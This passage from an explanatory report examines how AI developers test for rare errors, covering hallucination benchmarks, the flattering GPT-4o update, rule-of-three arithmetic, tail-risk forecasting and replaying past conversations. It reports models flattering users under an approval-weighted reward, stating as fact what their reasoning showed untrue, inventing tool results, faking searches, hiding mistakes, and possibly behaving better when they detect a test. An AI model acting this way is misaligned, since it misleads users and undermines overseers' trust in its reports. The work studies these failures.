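Anthropic tests whether its models know the answer and whether they admit it when they don't. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the company's results for its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, including a test on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered wrongly 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. If all its other responses were correct, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

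Another of Anthropic's tests used questions with false assumptions. The model rejected 80.0% of them, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The test is relevant to invented references because users often assume that a source exists, as Schwartz did when he asked for more cases. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can be compared with one another but not with older results.

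Mythos Preview answered about 70% of the questions correctly on two general knowledge tests. Google reported a similar score of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on one of them, SimpleQA Verified, in its November 2025 model card, which also lists hallucination as a general limitation. These percentages don't show whether the models declined to answer the remaining questions or invented answers to them, and Kalai and colleagues' criticism of right-or-wrong grading applies to both.

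In these tests, no developer asked a model for a list of references and checked whether each one existed, as Xu and colleagues did. Developers may run such a test without publishing it, but the public results don't separate fabricated references from other factual errors.

### How the flattering update passed its tests

Several favourable tests missed the same fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching the model in May 2024. Each combined many small changes, which teams had tested separately.

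OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first public explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully that the update had changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

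A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on users' approval. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With w = 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. With w = 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.74. Two changes that each added 0.2 to the weight would both look harmless when tested separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

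The benchmarks and the A/B test had both looked good, but the A/B test partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used in training and had helped cause the problem. Answers that pleased users scored higher in both training and the test, so the A/B result was weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

Some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but they complained mainly about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but it had not made any of this part of the launch tests.

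OpenAI released the update because trial users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest failure of the episode was that OpenAI had given more weight to automated tests and A/B results than to the people who had used the model.

OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version over about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, and block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was hard to quantify. It also planned an extra trial with volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle.

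### Is release a necessary test?

Developers argue that some faults appear only when many people use a product. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that it cannot predict every issue, and that real use helps it find subtle problems and learn what matters to users. It had recently realised how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier and was therefore hard for testers to prepare for.

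Developers can also fix a product after release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced an update that made GPT‑5.6 Sol more reliable with facts for paying customers (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The following month the company disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing such cases lets other developers test for the same faults before their own users find them.

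Critics reply that testing a product after release exposes its users to the errors. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released the flattering update, and few of them knew that the company was still learning how the update behaved. Jones thought Microsoft should take Copilot Designer off the market until it had better safeguards. Willison's criticism is narrower but harder to answer, because people had sensed the problem before the launch.

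A limited trial offers much of the same information as a full release at less risk, as the DALL·E 3 trial showed. But the sycophancy update had also been through a limited trial, and more users would not have helped if OpenAI had kept counting their approval as success. A trial or full release works as a test only if the developer sees the fault in a form it recognises as a fault.

Live use is therefore a poor way to find errors that users don't notice, such as an invented sentence in a medical note or a nonexistent paper in a student's reading list. Developers can find these errors better by testing transcription on silent recordings and checking references against a library catalogue.

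The argument for release is also weaker when the developer already knows about the fault. OpenAI said at ChatGPT's launch that it could make things up, so the company did not learn this from *Mata v. Avianca*. The case did show that a busy lawyer might submit ChatGPT's invented citations to a court without verifying them.

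## The arithmetic of rare errors and large user numbers

Developers are right that some errors appear only after release, because a popular product gets more use in a day than testers could give it in months. An error that occurs once in 100,000 uses will probably not turn up in 10,000 tests, but at 10 million uses a day it happens about 100 times a day. This excuses a developer only if the error is that rare, and most measured rates for the three errors are far higher.

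### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each use of a product has the same probability p of causing an error, independently of other uses. The chance that n tests produce no errors is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/100,000 and n = 10,000, this is 0.905, so the developer sees no errors about 90% of the time.

To find how many tests give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, set the chance of a clean result to 5% and take logarithms:

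(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

n ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 uses, the answer is about 300,000 tests.

The same equation also gives the *rule of three*, which says that after n tests without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to doctors who had performed or read about a series of operations without a complication. A surgeon with 300 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 1%, but not a rate of one in 200.

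The table applies the rule to a product with 10 million uses a day.

| Tests, all without an error | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | 95% upper limit on the rate | Errors a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.003% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.001% | 100 |

The last column gives an upper limit on daily errors rather than a forecast. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3,000 errors a day, 30 times the true number in this example. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that such limits can mislead people who use them in later calculations, and recommend using all the available information. For a chatbot, that could include the previous version's error rate.

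The rule also assumes that testers recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. If testers notice only half the errors, they need 600,000 tests instead of 300,000. Automated checking makes that many tests practical, but when errors are this rare, most of those it flags would probably be false alarms.

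### Where the sum fails

An average error rate can hide a group of users who meet the error much more often. Suppose the error never affects 99% of users but occurs once in 1,000 uses for the remaining 1%. The average is one in 100,000, and 10,000 tests on a representative mix of users would miss the error about 90% of the time, because only about 100 of those tests would involve the affected group. A developer who suspected which group was affected could test 3,000 cases from that group alone and have a 95% chance of finding the error, whereas a representative mix would require about 300,000 tests for the same chance.

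*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out that the rule of three applies to each group separately. If 100 of 10,000 error-free recordings come from people with aphasia, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03% overall but 3% for those speakers.

Errors also become more frequent when users copy the requests that cause them. Suppose a product is used 10 million times a day, and one request that always causes an error normally makes up one use in 100,000. If somebody posts the request online and one in every 1,000 uses the next day is a copy, the product makes 10,000 errors that day instead of 100. Something like this happened when iPhone users repeated the "racist" dictation test, and when requests to Grok surged after Elon Musk shared examples of its sexualised edits.

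Small changes in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the system. One question about spreading xenophobia had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the estimate for the worst of its 25 rewordings was 19%. A developer who tested only the original wording would almost certainly have missed the problem.

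OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6 that error rates on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's tests with live ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in response to 6.7% of difficult prompts but in only 0.11% of live replies, about a sixtieth as often.

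The failure rate on difficult test prompts and the rate in live use don't always rise and fall together. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on difficult sexual prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the live rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the new model was safer in this respect.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

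Two models can also pass the same test and then behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image recognition model, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the model's starting values. On ordinary photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

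The researchers call the cause *underspecification*. Many solutions do equally well on the training data and the standard test, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers show only the growth rate, β − 1/D. The values β = 0.2 and D = 10 give growth of 0.1 a day, and so do β = 0.6 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data, but the first leads to a peak with about 15% of the population infectious, and the second to only about 1.5%. More early case numbers would barely help to tell them apart.

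D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained copies of a model often fail in different ways, so differences between real conditions and the training data cannot be the only cause of failures in use. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Copies of a language model rated the similarity of sentences about equally well but differed widely in how strongly they linked jobs with gender. The correlation between those links and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

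These models are much older and smaller than current chatbots, and none of them generated portraits or transcripts. But the same thing could happen when a developer retrains a headshot generator. The new version could match the old one on picture quality but put women in lower necklines, so the developer would have to check the clothing in its pictures again.

### Forecasting from the worst results

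A developer may be able to forecast an error that has not yet appeared from how close the test prompts came to causing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this with Anthropic's models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They reasoned that most of the risk comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to cause the error, and that the highest risk from any single prompt rises predictably as the number of prompts grows.

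Their method has four steps.

1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to have the model answer the same prompt many times.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
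4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 causes the error 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 causes it 0.1% of the time. −ln p then falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which means it is multiplied by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should cause the error about 2% of the time.

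Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a product look safer than it is.

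If a forecast of 100 errors a day is off by a factor of ten, the true number could be 10 or 1,000. In most of these experiments, the researchers also forecast the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, they counted actual answers that contained a key word, and the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, and they forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Only ten prompts determine the line, so an unlucky selection can skew it.

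Repeated answers are expensive too. Asking 1,000 prompts 300 times each takes 300,000 answers, as many as the rule of three requires for an error that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Angell and colleagues reduced this cost by deliberately making a version of the model that misbehaves more often. They sample answers from the altered version and give each bad answer a weight:

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the altered model

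If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a certain bad answer, each appearance of that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. Acceptable answers get a weight of zero, and the average weight across all answers estimates the real model's error rate for that prompt. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for hallucinations, though only on 20 leading questions and two small open models. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but an outside tester of a commercial chatbot usually does not.

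### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI now also tests new models on conversations that users had with older ones. Williams and colleagues take a conversation, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checks the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on live conversations to check the forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed.

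Among types of disallowed content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some were much further off.

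| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning indicated was untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for inventing tool results was excellent, but the one for the browser trick was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, though they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that had changed substantially. The researchers finalised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the live results. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation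 and the real product, and estimated that a perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5.

GPT-5.2 also rarely classifies replayed conversations as tests, which matters if models behave better when they detect a test. It classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for live ones. In each group of traditional tests, it classed at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests.

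The method is likely to miss problems with new features, because past users could not have used them. Conversations from before X introduced its image-editing feature in December 2025 would have included few, if any, of the requests that followed. For technical reasons, Williams and colleagues also excluded conversations with attached files, including uploaded selfies and sound recordings, so their results provide little evidence about sexualised portraits or misheard sounds.

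The table's first row covers only some fabricated references. It counts a reply only if the model's reasoning showed that the information was untrue, so it would leave out replies in which a chatbot invents a paper and treats it as real.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure errors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Noticing an unfamiliar kind of error takes more than one example. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 live conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they therefore assumed that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, finding nothing ruled out only rates above about one in 35,000, compared with one in 233,000 under the rule of three.

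Outside researchers can try the same approach with public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate 95% of the time. The errors were much larger for behaviours involving tool use, which was rare in the old conversations.

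By the time it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added forecasts from replayed conversations to its system card, alongside the results for difficult prompts.

### Are any of the three errors this rare?

At the rates researchers have measured, a modest test would usually find all three errors. The last column shows how many independent tests are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

| Product and test material | Measured error rate | Tests needed |
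|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short college papers, 2023 | 18% of references fabricated | 16 references |
| ChatGPT-5, questions on orthopaedics, 2026 | 7.1% of references fabricated | 41 references |
| Whisper, interviews, 2023 | 1.2% of transcripts with invented text | 249 transcripts |
| DALL·E 3 at launch, difficult but innocent prompts | 0.7% of pictures suggestive | 427 pictures |
| Whisper large-v3, carefully read recordings | 0.01% of clips with obvious failures | About 30,000 clips |

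As chatbots improve, fabricated references may become rare enough for developers to miss in testing. If a future product invents one reference in 100,000, its developer will need to check about 300,000 references to be fairly sure of finding an invented one, though software can look up most of them automatically.

It is more plausible that sexualised portraits are hard to find, because the rate may depend on the template and the customer. An app with 20 templates, two gender settings and customers of six broad skin tones has 240 combinations. Checking each one for an error rate of 0.7% takes about 100,000 pictures. A company can generate that many, but people would have to look at a large share of them if its classifier missed open blazers. But a much smaller test would have found the fault in an app that returned 16 topless pictures in a batch of 100.

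Some misheard sounds are probably rare as well. Few police officers write reports while *The Princess and the Frog* is playing, and a tester might never think of it. But a few recordings with any television on would be enough to reveal that the software confuses a television with the people in the room. Invented text also accumulates over long recordings, so a rate that looks low per segment can still affect many users.

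The error in the last row of the table is rare only in recordings of people reading clearly. Zolkepli found a 55% rate for AudioSet's YouTube clips, and at that rate four clips are enough for a 95% chance of at least one error.
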